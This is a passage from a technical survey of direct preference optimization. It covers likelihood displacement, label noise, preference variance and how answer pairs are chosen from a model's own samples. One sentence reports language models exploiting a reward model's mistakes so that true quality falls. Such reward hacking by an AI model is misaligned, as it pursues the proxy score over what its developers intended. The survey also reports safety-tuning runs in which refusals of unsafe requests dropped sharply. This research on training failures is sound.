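When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, and whether that does harm depends on which ones gain. The chosen answer in a same-policy pair is only the better of two samples, and better answers may exist. Yuan and colleagues therefore object only where the chosen answer is known to be good, such as a human demonstration or the output of a much stronger model, or where the rejected answer must become rarer.

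### Where the missing probability goes

In *Smaug*, published early in 2024, Pal and colleagues linked the fall in probability to pairs of similar answers. According to Houliston and colleagues, *Smaug* treats writing as a series of single-token choices and shows that DPO can make both answers less likely when they differ by only a few edits.

Yuan and colleagues tested how shared words affect training on GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, which they trained to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen and rejected answers were "Positive" and "Negative" (or the reverse), either alone or followed by the same words. The chosen answer became more likely only when the label stood alone. Its probability fell when "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further when the shared ending was longer.

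The results follow the trend the theory predicts but not the sign of the change. In the runs with shared endings, the inner product never exceeded the chosen answer's squared length, so the formula predicted a rise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose. The data may also have contributed, because an answer chosen for happy messages was rejected for unhappy ones, and the single-pair formula leaves out such conflicts.

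In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) removed most of these complications by training models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. The chosen token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training in every setting they reported. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They named this effect likelihood displacement, and call it benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

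Their explanation starts from the vector that the last layer stores for each token. The model compares this vector with its hidden state to compute the token's logit. Training pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, presumably including the sense of refusal, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remainder can point towards an unrelated token or even one with the opposite meaning.

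For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, call the total H_c, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H_r. Then

CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|².

This score has the same form as the condition above, with summed hidden states in place of the score vectors. The higher the score, the more the chosen answer's probability should fall. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no gradients. The score needed testing because its derivation assumes that training can set hidden states freely and replaces a set of coefficients, most of them positive, with 1.

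Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs spanning the lowest to the highest scores, and trained on each group separately. In all the models they tried, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Neither edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, nor the similarity of the last hidden states predicted displacement. Edit distance is therefore a poor warning sign in ordinary chat data, even if the argument about shared endings is sound.

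However, CHES partly measures length. Almost all hidden states of current models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected answer raises the score by adding terms. The highest-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. This agrees with the condition that the rejected score vector must be the longer one, but it makes "similarity" a slightly misleading name for the raw score. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version when they later filtered data.

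That filtering was part of their most serious test, which trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model answered every request twice to produce same-policy pairs, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and PairRM chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another had moved probability away from both and towards compliant answers.

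Pairs with two refusals, or with two answers that complied, tended to have higher length-corrected CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matching pair alone also lowered refusal rates. But safety training is unusually vulnerable to displacement, because the model can easily shift to the opposite of the chosen answer, and that opposite is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so much of the displacement there may be benign.

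In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as DPO is designed to do. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it wasn't in the data. When they took one step on many pairs together, many of the chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to semantic correlation, meaning that an update to one answer also affects others that resemble it. Their theorems treat each answer's change as independent of the others, so only the experiment supports this explanation.

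Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that different answers have almost perpendicular gradients, as random vectors in a very large space would. If that held for score vectors, the inner product between two answers' score vectors would be close to zero, and no single pair could lower the probability of its own chosen answer. But two answers sampled for the same prompt are hardly random vectors, and Yuan and colleagues measured positive cosines whenever the answers shared an ending.

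Ma and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to an answer's probability. That derivative contains 1 divided by the probability, so the less likely answer, usually the rejected one, has the larger derivative. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, use the same factor to argue that updates grow without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. This argument overstates the size of the step, because training changes logits and can't set probabilities directly. When a token is very unlikely, a change in its logit barely changes its probability, which offsets the large factor. In the gradient for one pair, both score vectors carry the same weight, and any imbalance comes from the lengths of the vectors.

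Other recent papers describe in more detail how probability falls. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes "squeezing", in which probability concentrates on answers the model was already confident about while both answers in the pair become less likely. It also describes a "valley collapse", in which text that was already unlikely loses far more probability than other text.

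Some reports use "likelihood displacement" more loosely than Razin and colleagues do. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, the chosen answer's implicit reward (beta times the increase in its log-probability over the reference model) rises and then falls to about +2, while the rejected answer's falls to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. But a reward of +2 means that the chosen answer has lost only part of its earlier gain and is still more likely than it was at the start, so under Razin and colleagues' definition it hasn't been displaced.

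### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, multiplied by a constant α. At the start of training with beta 0.1, DPO gives each score vector a coefficient of 0.05, and the extra term raises the chosen one's to 0.05 + α. In the example with lengths 1 and 1.5, the chosen answer's log-probability stops falling once α reaches about 0.018. Above roughly 0.033, the rejected answer's log-probability starts to rise too, because the two score vectors are so closely aligned. The remedy therefore works as intended only in a narrow range of α when the answers are this similar. At α = 1, a common setting according to Cho and colleagues, the rejected answer's log-probability rises more than the chosen one's, so the margin shrinks.

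Cho and colleagues also find that the DPO part fades as the margin grows while α stays fixed, so training gradually becomes imitation of the chosen answers and can move the model far from its reference. In their toy example, α values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behaviour unchanged, 1 worked well and 10 was much too large. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

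DPO-Positive, the remedy from *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its value under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever nonzero probability the chosen answer ends up with. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the current model and the reference model. The reference model's share never disappears, so pushing the rejected answer's probability down lowers the loss less and less. With an equal mixture, the chosen answer can't lose more than half its original probability, so answer A's log-probability could fall from −120 to about −120.7 at worst. The proof of this limit covers a single pair and requires the loss to fall at every step, which training on batches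 of many pairs doesn't guarantee.

*BPO* (2025) compares how far the chosen answer has risen with how far the rejected one has fallen, and trains on whichever has moved less, so the loss can't improve through the rejected answer alone. But this doesn't stop the two answers from moving together. With an inner product of 1.35, a step that raises the chosen answer by 1 still raises the rejected one by 1.35. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the balance with an extra term built from random parts of the two answers, and reports gains of up to 9.19% over DPO. The term adds two settings to tune.

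Filtering changes the data instead. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Filtering this way is expensive for anyone who has paid to sample and judge every pair, because it discards at least 85% of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a separate, gradient-free training method for low-margin pairs.

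Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each score vector by its own length before subtracting. This guarantees that, for a small step on one pair, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise. In the example, the chosen answer now gains 0.10 and the rejected one loses 0.15. But the gap widens by only 0.25, less than half the 0.55 from ordinary DPO, because two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 still nearly cancel. Yuan and colleagues also suggest a loss that compares only the tokens that carry the contrast, such as "cold" and "hot", and ignores the shared words around them. That would remove the cause of the entanglement, but the model would have to learn which tokens those are. They present both ideas as possible designs and don't show that either trains a better model.

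## Why noisy labels and small reward gaps slow learning

The earlier calculation for a single pair assumed that the label was correct. A wrong label produces an equally large update in the opposite direction, and voters who follow the Bradley-Terry model mislabel pair A–B 45% of the time. Over many such labels, each wrong label cancels a right one, so the model improves only from the right labels left over.

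### How many labels a pair needs

Suppose many people label the same pair, and each picks the better answer with probability p = σ(reward gap). At the start of training, right and wrong labels push equally hard in opposite directions along the score difference d, so the average push is 2p − 1 times the push from a correct label. Individual pushes vary around this average with a variance of 4p(1 − p), in units of one push squared. Dividing the average by the square root of the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio of one label:

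(2p − 1) / √(4p(1 − p)) = sinh(reward gap / 2).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is almost equal to its input for small inputs and grows exponentially for large ones. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about half the reward gap when the gap is small. Averaging n independent labels leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √n, so the ratio grows by a factor of √n.

| | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
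| Reward gap | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Probability that a label is right | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Average push (2p − 1) | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Spread of the pushes | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of one label | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Independent labels needed for a ratio of 1 | 100 | 1 |

If 100 people vote between A and B, and a coin flip decides any tie, the majority picks A about 84% of the time. The majority of 100 votes between A and B is therefore slightly less reliable than a single vote between A and C.

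The ratio doesn't depend on the length of d, because a short score difference weakens pushes in the right and wrong directions equally. Two nearly identical answers can have a good ratio if one of them leaves out a crucial "never", while two very different answers of equal quality have a ratio of zero. But the length of d still affects how fast the margin grows. With correct labels, the margin of A–C grew nine times as fast as that of A–B, and with noisy labels it grows about 69 times as fast on average.

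Hardly anyone collects 100 labels per pair. A typical dataset has one label for each of many pairs, so the noise averages out only to the extent that the pairs teach the same thing. If 100 pairs each contrast complete instructions with instructions that skip a step, their score differences share a direction. Updates in that direction add up, while the label errors largely cancel. Anything specific to one pair, such as the cold rinse, is still learned from a single label.

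Scoring the same pair 100 times with one reward model doesn't help either, because the result is the same each time. The labels have no random noise, but they can still be wrong. If the reward model consistently favours long answers, for example, the model being trained learns that bias.

Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model agreed with 70–80% of the labels in four public datasets, which gives a rough estimate of label noise. If the reward model and the original labellers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right 82–89% of the time, and the average push toward the better answer would be 63–77% as large as with perfect labels. If they shared biases, their true accuracy would be lower than this estimate. Labels on close pairs should also be less accurate than average.

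In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) added noise to UltraFeedback by reversing 10% or 20% of the labels at random, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it. The model scored 7.52 out of 10 on MT-Bench before DPO and 8.15 after training on the original labels. It scored 7.92 with 10% of the labels reversed and 7.68 with 20% reversed.

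Reversing a share ε of the labels multiplies the average push by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 when 10% of the labels are reversed and 0.6 when 20% are. The gain from DPO fell further, to 63% of its original size with 10% reversed and 25% with 20%, probably because training went through the data about three times, which gave the model time to memorise wrong labels. A version of DPO that began with simple prompts and clear pairs kept 86% of its gain with 10% reversed and 69% with 20%.

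### How little the loss can fall

The reward gap also limits how much the model can gain by learning a pair. If the margin is m and new voters keep labelling the pair, the expected DPO loss is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest when the margin m equals the reward gap. For A–B, moving from the starting point to this margin lowers the loss by only 0.005, from 0.693 to 0.688. For A–C, the loss falls by 0.328, to 0.365. When the gap is small, the largest possible fall is about the square of the gap divided by 8, so halving the gap cuts the possible fall to about a quarter.

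| DPO margin | Expected loss, A–B | Expected loss, A–C | Loss on one stored label for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.561 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 1.819 | 0.495 | 0.018 |

The last column is the loss that DPO minimises when each pair has one fixed label. It falls at the same rate for both pairs and keeps falling however large the margin gets. At a margin of 2 on A–B, the training loss has fallen to 0.127, but the expected loss on new votes has risen above its starting value. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a preference people hold. If B happens to be labelled the preferred answer, the training loss falls in the same way while the margin grows in the wrong direction.

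### The average over all pairs from one prompt

In same-policy training, the pair itself is also random, because the model draws two independent answers, which a judge then labels. Averaging over these draws gives two results, both derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

Let w(y) be the win rate of answer y, the probability that the judge prefers y to another random answer by the same model to the same prompt. The average win rate is exactly 1/2, because each time one answer wins, another loses.

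Before labelling, the two answers are interchangeable, so the expected log-probability gap between them is zero. Labelling decides which one comes first in the subtraction. If the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability P, the pair contributes (2P − 1) · (log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)) on average. Averaging this over both draws gives

expected log-probability gap = 4 · Cov(w, log π).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the judge tends to prefer answers to which the model assigns higher probability. Suppose win rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is −0.3 because the judge favors long answers. The chosen answer's log-probability is then on average 4.8 lower than the rejected one's, close to the gap of −5 in pair A–C. Sampling both answers from the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen one is likely.

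The same steps work with score vectors in place of log-probabilities, and they give an expected score difference of 4 · Cov(w, g). Every pair has a weight of 1/2 at the start, so the first expected update is

η · 2β · Cov(w, g).

A model's score vectors average to zero over its own samples because its probabilities add up to one. The covariance therefore equals the gradient of the model's expected win rate against a frozen copy of itself. This is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning update that raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its reward. The first DPO step on same-policy pairs is thus, on average, a reinforcement learning step with the win rate as the reward. Later steps differ because the margins spread out and the stored pairs no longer come from the current model.

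By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, the length of the expected gradient is at most 2β times the standard deviation of the win rates times the root-mean-square length of the score vectors. If every answer wins about half its comparisons, the win rates barely vary, so the expected gradient is close to zero however different the texts are.

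The spread in win rates depends on the labelling as well as the answers. The next table assumes a model with only three equally likely answers, which are A, B and C in the first row. In the second row, an answer scoring 1.1 replaces C.

| Scores of the three answers | Spread of win rates if votes follow Bradley-Terry | Spread if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.0, −0.8 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
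| 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

With human voters, the win-rate spread for the three similar answers shrinks to about an eighth of its size, but a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring answer keeps the full spread even when the reward gaps are small. The risk is instead that the reward model ranks near-equal answers incorrectly.

### Preference variance as a measure of a prompt

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, quantify this concern for each prompt as preference variance, which is the variance of the probability of preferring one answer to another across pairs of answers sampled from the model. It is zero when both answers in every pair are equally likely to be preferred, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when one answer in every pair is certain to be preferred. To estimate it, they sample five answers per prompt,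 score them with a fixed reward model and convert each score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability.

Answers A, B and C have a preference variance of 0.092. Replacing C with the answer that scores 1.1 lowers it to 0.0012. For reward gaps this small, preference variance is about one eighth of the reward variance, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero.

When reward gaps are large, the sigmoid is nearly flat, and preference variance measures something different from the largest reward gap. If four answers are equally good and the fifth is terrible, only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner, and the variance is about 0.10. If all five answers are far apart in reward, the variance is nearly 0.25. A rule based only on the best and worst answers could rate the two prompts the same.

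The main theorem states that the length of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most

8β · L · γ · (preference variance)^(1/3),

where L is the maximum answer length and γ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's logits. The proof divides the pairs by whether their preference probability lies within some distance c of 1/2. Pairs inside that range contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of pairs outside it to the preference variance divided by c². The value of c that minimises the total gives the cube root, so a thousandfold fall in preference variance lowers the limit only tenfold.

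The theorem does not describe the gradient DPO uses at the start of training. Its preference probabilities come from the model's implicit rewards, which are all zero at that point, so every probability is 1/2 and preference variance is zero for every prompt. The theorem then implies a zero gradient, which would mean training could never begin. When a judge supplies the labels, the covariance formula shows that the expected gradient is usually not zero.

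The discrepancy comes from the first line of the proof, where Guo and colleagues draw the "chosen" and "rejected" answers independently from the model, and no judge decides which is which. The labels are therefore random, and random labels produce an average gradient of zero at the start of training. So the theorem concerns a gradient computed without preference judgments.

The second theorem replaces the implicit rewards with those of an external reward model and adds an error term. One part of that term is twice the largest difference between the two kinds of reward. For the stain answers, this part is at least 2.4 at the start of training, almost ten times the highest possible preference variance. The resulting limit is too loose to be useful for comparing prompts.

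The underlying intuition survives if the preference variance comes from the judge's probabilities. A preference probability depends on two answers, and each contributes its own win-rate variance, so the variance of the win rates is at most half the preference variance. Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz limit, this means that the expected gradient at the start is no longer than

√2 · β · √(preference variance) · (root-mean-square length of the score vectors).

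This limit is again derived, and the derivation assumes that labels follow the judge's probabilities. If the higher-scoring answer always wins, the preference variance of the actual choices is 0.25 for every prompt without ties, and the limit no longer distinguishes between those prompts. Because it is only an upper limit, a high preference variance allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

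### Training on prompts with high and low preference variance

The experimental results don't depend on the proof. Guo and colleagues split prompts into halves with higher and lower preference variance, and added a random half for comparison. For each prompt, they used the best of the model's five answers as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. On Chatbot Arena prompts, the training loss of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell fastest and furthest with the high-variance half and slowest with the low-variance half. The DPO margin followed the same order.

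The benchmark scores below are win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval: high | Random | Low | Arena-Hard: high | Random | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
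| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

The high-variance half scored higher than the low-variance half in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.3 points. Standard errors were typically 1 to 2 points, so a single difference such as 36.2 against 34.8 could be chance. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference. The high-variance half also led when the researchers lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.01, with AlpacaEval scores of 36.8 against 34.9 for Llama on UltraFeedback.

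DPO on the low-variance half of the UltraFeedback prompts still raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 10.0 points from a baseline of 24.8, compared with 11.4 points for the high-variance half. Pairing the best and worst of five answers probably helped, because it uses the widest reward gap among each prompt's answers. Using two random answers per prompt would have been a harder test of whether a model can learn from low-variance prompts.

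Guo and colleagues also compared choosing prompts by preference variance with choosing the half that had the largest reward gap between any two answers. They trained Llama on two more datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT, and chose the prompts using reward models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. Preference variance scored higher in all six cases. Its length-corrected lead was largest with the 3-billion-parameter reward model on both datasets, although they report that the lead widens with the weakest reward model. On HH-RLHF, the lead was 0.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, 2.1 with the 3-billion and 1.1 with the 1-billion. On WebGPT, it was 0.5, 1.7 and 0.9.

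Llama trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval and 30.3 on Arena-Hard. Training on every prompt gave final scores of 32.5 and 28.8. Both runs went through their data twice, so the smaller one needed about a tenth of the training steps.

The lack of a run on a random 10% of the data weakens the conclusion, because the advantage could come partly from training for fewer steps. Llama's own answers determined which prompts to keep, but the answer pairs came with the dataset, so the result gives little evidence about how much signal a same-policy pair provides. Guo and colleagues present the result as a saving in human annotation, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Djuhera and colleagues note.

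### Flat landscapes in reinforcement learning

The cube-root theorem adapts an earlier result about reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the gradient of a prompt's expected reward is at most 6Lγ times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. This bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so if all of a model's likely answers are equally bad, reinforcement learning gets almost no training signal.

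The experiments used small older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation tasks of the GRUE benchmark. On three of the tasks, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can be slow when rewards vary little, even if poor exploration isn't the cause. Razin and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact average gradient, so learning didn't depend on the model happening to sample a good answer. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs with little reward spread, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum on the same inputs.

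A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning fixed much of the problem. On NarrativeQA, it raised the final training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. Fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual steps reached 96% of the reward from a full round.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more alike in wording while making their rewards more varied. Before fine-tuning, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so their answers varied but were nearly all worthless. A little fine-tuning added some good answers to the mix, which widened the range of rewards.

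Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the variance of a prompt's rewards is half the average squared reward gap between two answers sampled independently from the same policy. If a prompt has low reward variance, its same-policy pairs therefore typically have small gaps.

As the reward variance falls, the time reinforcement learning needs for a given gain in expected reward provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The proof relies on both the starting gradient and the higher derivatives being small, because a small gradient could otherwise grow quickly during training.

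In the main experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with several reward models, and ArmoRM's scores were treated as the true quality. One reward model ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but gave the answers nearly equal scores. Training with it raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate models that separated the answers better. One of these ranked only 66% of Pythia's own answer pairs correctly but had almost six times the reward variance of the perfectly accurate model.

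Across the six reward models, not counting ArmoRM, the rise in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only six cases, and the second is negative partly because the perfectly accurate model had low variance. The advantage of a less accurate reward model can also be temporary. In longer runs with such a model, true quality stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

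This experiment doesn't apply directly to DPO. If the higher-scoring answer is always labeled the winner, compressing all the scores without changing their order leaves every label the same. The perfectly accurate reward model and ArmoRM would then produce identical DPO datasets and training runs. Compression matters only if the labels or the loss reflect the size of the gap, as labels do when people's votes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

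With both methods, the same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and another's poorly, so reward gaps measured on one model's samples do not reliably predict the gaps on another's.

### Measuring the noise in gradients

A small average gradient is only half of a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Li and colleagues tried to trace the other half, the variance, to its sources. They write each pair's gradient as a weight, σ(−m), times the score difference d, and split the variance of the gradient into two parts:

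(average weight)² · variance of d + average squared length of d · variance of the weight.

The split is exact if the weight and d are independent. Li and colleagues attribute the first part to prompt complexity. They measure this by sampling ten answers and computing how much their perplexity varies, where perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts each answer. They attribute the second part to pairwise distinguishability, the absolute difference between the judge's scores for the two answers.

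That second attribution doesn't fit the start of training, when every weight is 1/2 and the weights therefore have zero variance. A reversed label changes the sign of d, so label noise enters through the first part. Li and colleagues argue that the margins of hard-to-distinguish pairs fluctuate around zero and make the weights swing between 0 and 1. But margins between −0.2 and 0.2 give weights only between 0.45 and 0.55, and weights near 0 and 1 require margins of several units in both directions.

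To check their analysis, they trained a standard DPO model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and measured the variance of the gradient's length in each of nine groups of answer pairs. The values are in units of 0.0001.

| | Low distinguishability | Middle | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prompt complexity | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High prompt complexity | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

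Variance is 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones. It is unclear whether variance rises or falls as pairs become clearer. If the column headings are taken literally, the clearest pairs have up to twice the variance of the least clear ones. That would contradict the argument that unclear pairs are noisier, but it would agree with the single-pair formula, since a longer d leaves more room for variation.

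The headings may instead refer to difficulty ranks. Later in the paper, Li and colleagues give the clearest pairs the lowest rank. The standard DPO model's win rates fall along the distinguishability axis of their grid, and they also treat the last column as the least clear pairs when discussing group sizes. If the variance table follows the same convention, it supports their argument. The paper doesn't make clear which reading is right, so we can't tell from the table whether similar pairs have noisier gradients.

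The variance in gradient length also doesn't measure the noise that wrong labels cause. At the start of training, flipping a label reverses the gradient's direction without changing its length, so a group with half its labels flipped could have the same variance in length as a group with perfect labels.

### Whether Adam makes up for small gradients

When a dataset contains only similar pairs and every label is correct, Adam's rescaling largely makes up for the small score differences. It can't do the same for label noise, because it enlarges correct and incorrect updates alike. Suppose the model trains repeatedly on the same pair, with a new vote each time, and Adam gives every step a length of 1. While the margin is still small, 100 steps on A–B move the model forward by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. On A–C, they move it forward by 76 on average, with a standard deviation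 of 6.5. Doubling the learning rate doubles all four numbers, so the ratio of average movement to standard deviation stays the same for each pair.

Larger batches help because the errors partly cancel before Adam rescales the result. With 32 independent votes per batch, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.57 for A–B and 6.6 for A–C. The average step forward rises from 10% to 49% of full length for A–B and from 76% to 99% for A–C, but each step uses 32 labels instead of one.

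Adam also does not restore the weak pairs' share of the update in a mixed dataset, since it rescales the whole batch's gradient at once. Razin and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about prompts with little reward spread, and they used Adam in both their benchmark runs and their exact-gradient experiments. Raising the learning rate on NarrativeQA lowered the training reward from 0.101 at the default rate to 0.012 at ten times that rate and 0.053 at a hundred times.

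Guo and colleagues trained a separate model on each half of the prompts, so the low-variance half did not compete with stronger pairs. They used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, which could rescale that half's gradients separately. The loss on the low-variance half still fell more slowly and ended higher.

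## Choosing and weighting pairs from the model's own samples

### What extra samples buy

The least compute-intensive way to avoid pairs like A–B is to sample more answers per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest. Each prompt still supplies one pair, so training takes the same compute. The extra compute goes to generating and scoring the answers.

If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of N answers is a fixed number of standard deviations.

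| Answers sampled (N) | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Added by each extra answer since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | – |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 0.01 |

With five samples per prompt, the gap between the best and worst answers is twice the gap between a random pair. If the gaps are small and the scores are accurate, one human label on the best and worst therefore carries about as much signal as four labels on random pairs. Doubling the gap again takes about 60 samples per prompt, or 3.6 million answers instead of 300,000 for the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback.

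These gaps are multiples of the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. If that standard deviation is only 0.1, ten samples give an expected gap of 0.31, so prompts with low preference variance still produce weak pairs.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* compared two samples with five on four models. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
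|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat data | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chat data | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

In three of the four models, the gain from DPO more than doubled. Five samples are now a common choice, also used in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025). The method is also used for large models. For the Ling models, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) pairs the best and worst of N answers on tasks with definite solutions, using questions that the model got right roughly 20% to 60% of the time. A batch of answers to such a question is likely to include both right and wrong ones.

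Adding best-of-N answers seems to help less when the model already generates fresh pairs throughout training. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), adding them raised ordinary DPO's win rate from 22.5 to 26.0, but online DPO's only from 33.2 to 34.1.

The number of sampled answers can vary by prompt. *BEACON* (2025) draws three answers, then checks after each further one whether to continue, up to 16. It drops prompts whose answers all receive the same score. The average number of samples it needed tended to fall in later rounds of DPO.

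In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) save more computation by choosing prompts before generating answers. Their system, DOTA, groups similar prompts, tries a few from each group and returns to the groups that yield useful pairs, while occasionally checking the others. They report results comparable to training on all the prompts, with about a third of the computation.

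DOTA measures how useful a pair is by subtracting the chosen answer's log-probability from the rejected answer's. A high score means the model strongly favours the rejected answer. With the log-probabilities from the stain example, A–B scores 8 and A–C scores 5, so DOTA would choose the pair with the missing rinse over the pair with the bleach. The paper justifies this score by arguing that a larger log-probability gap guarantees a larger gradient. But the gradient depends on how the two log-probabilities change with the parameters, which their current values don't determine. The savings were measured experimentally, so they don't depend on this argument.

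### Why the very worst answer makes a poor rejected answer

*Finding the Sweet Spot* found that pairing the best and worst of 200 samples does not beat pairing the best and worst of five, even though the gap between the two answers is wider. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 with five samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. The other three models did not improve steadily either.

To find out which pairs work, the researchers sampled 200 answers per UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8 and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and those with scores closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. Seven answers form 21 pairs, which gave 21 datasets. Training each of the four models on each dataset produced 84 trained models.

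Pairing a chosen answer at μ + 2σ with a rejected answer at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2 with this pairing. A smaller repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in detail.

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer: highest score | Chosen answer: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
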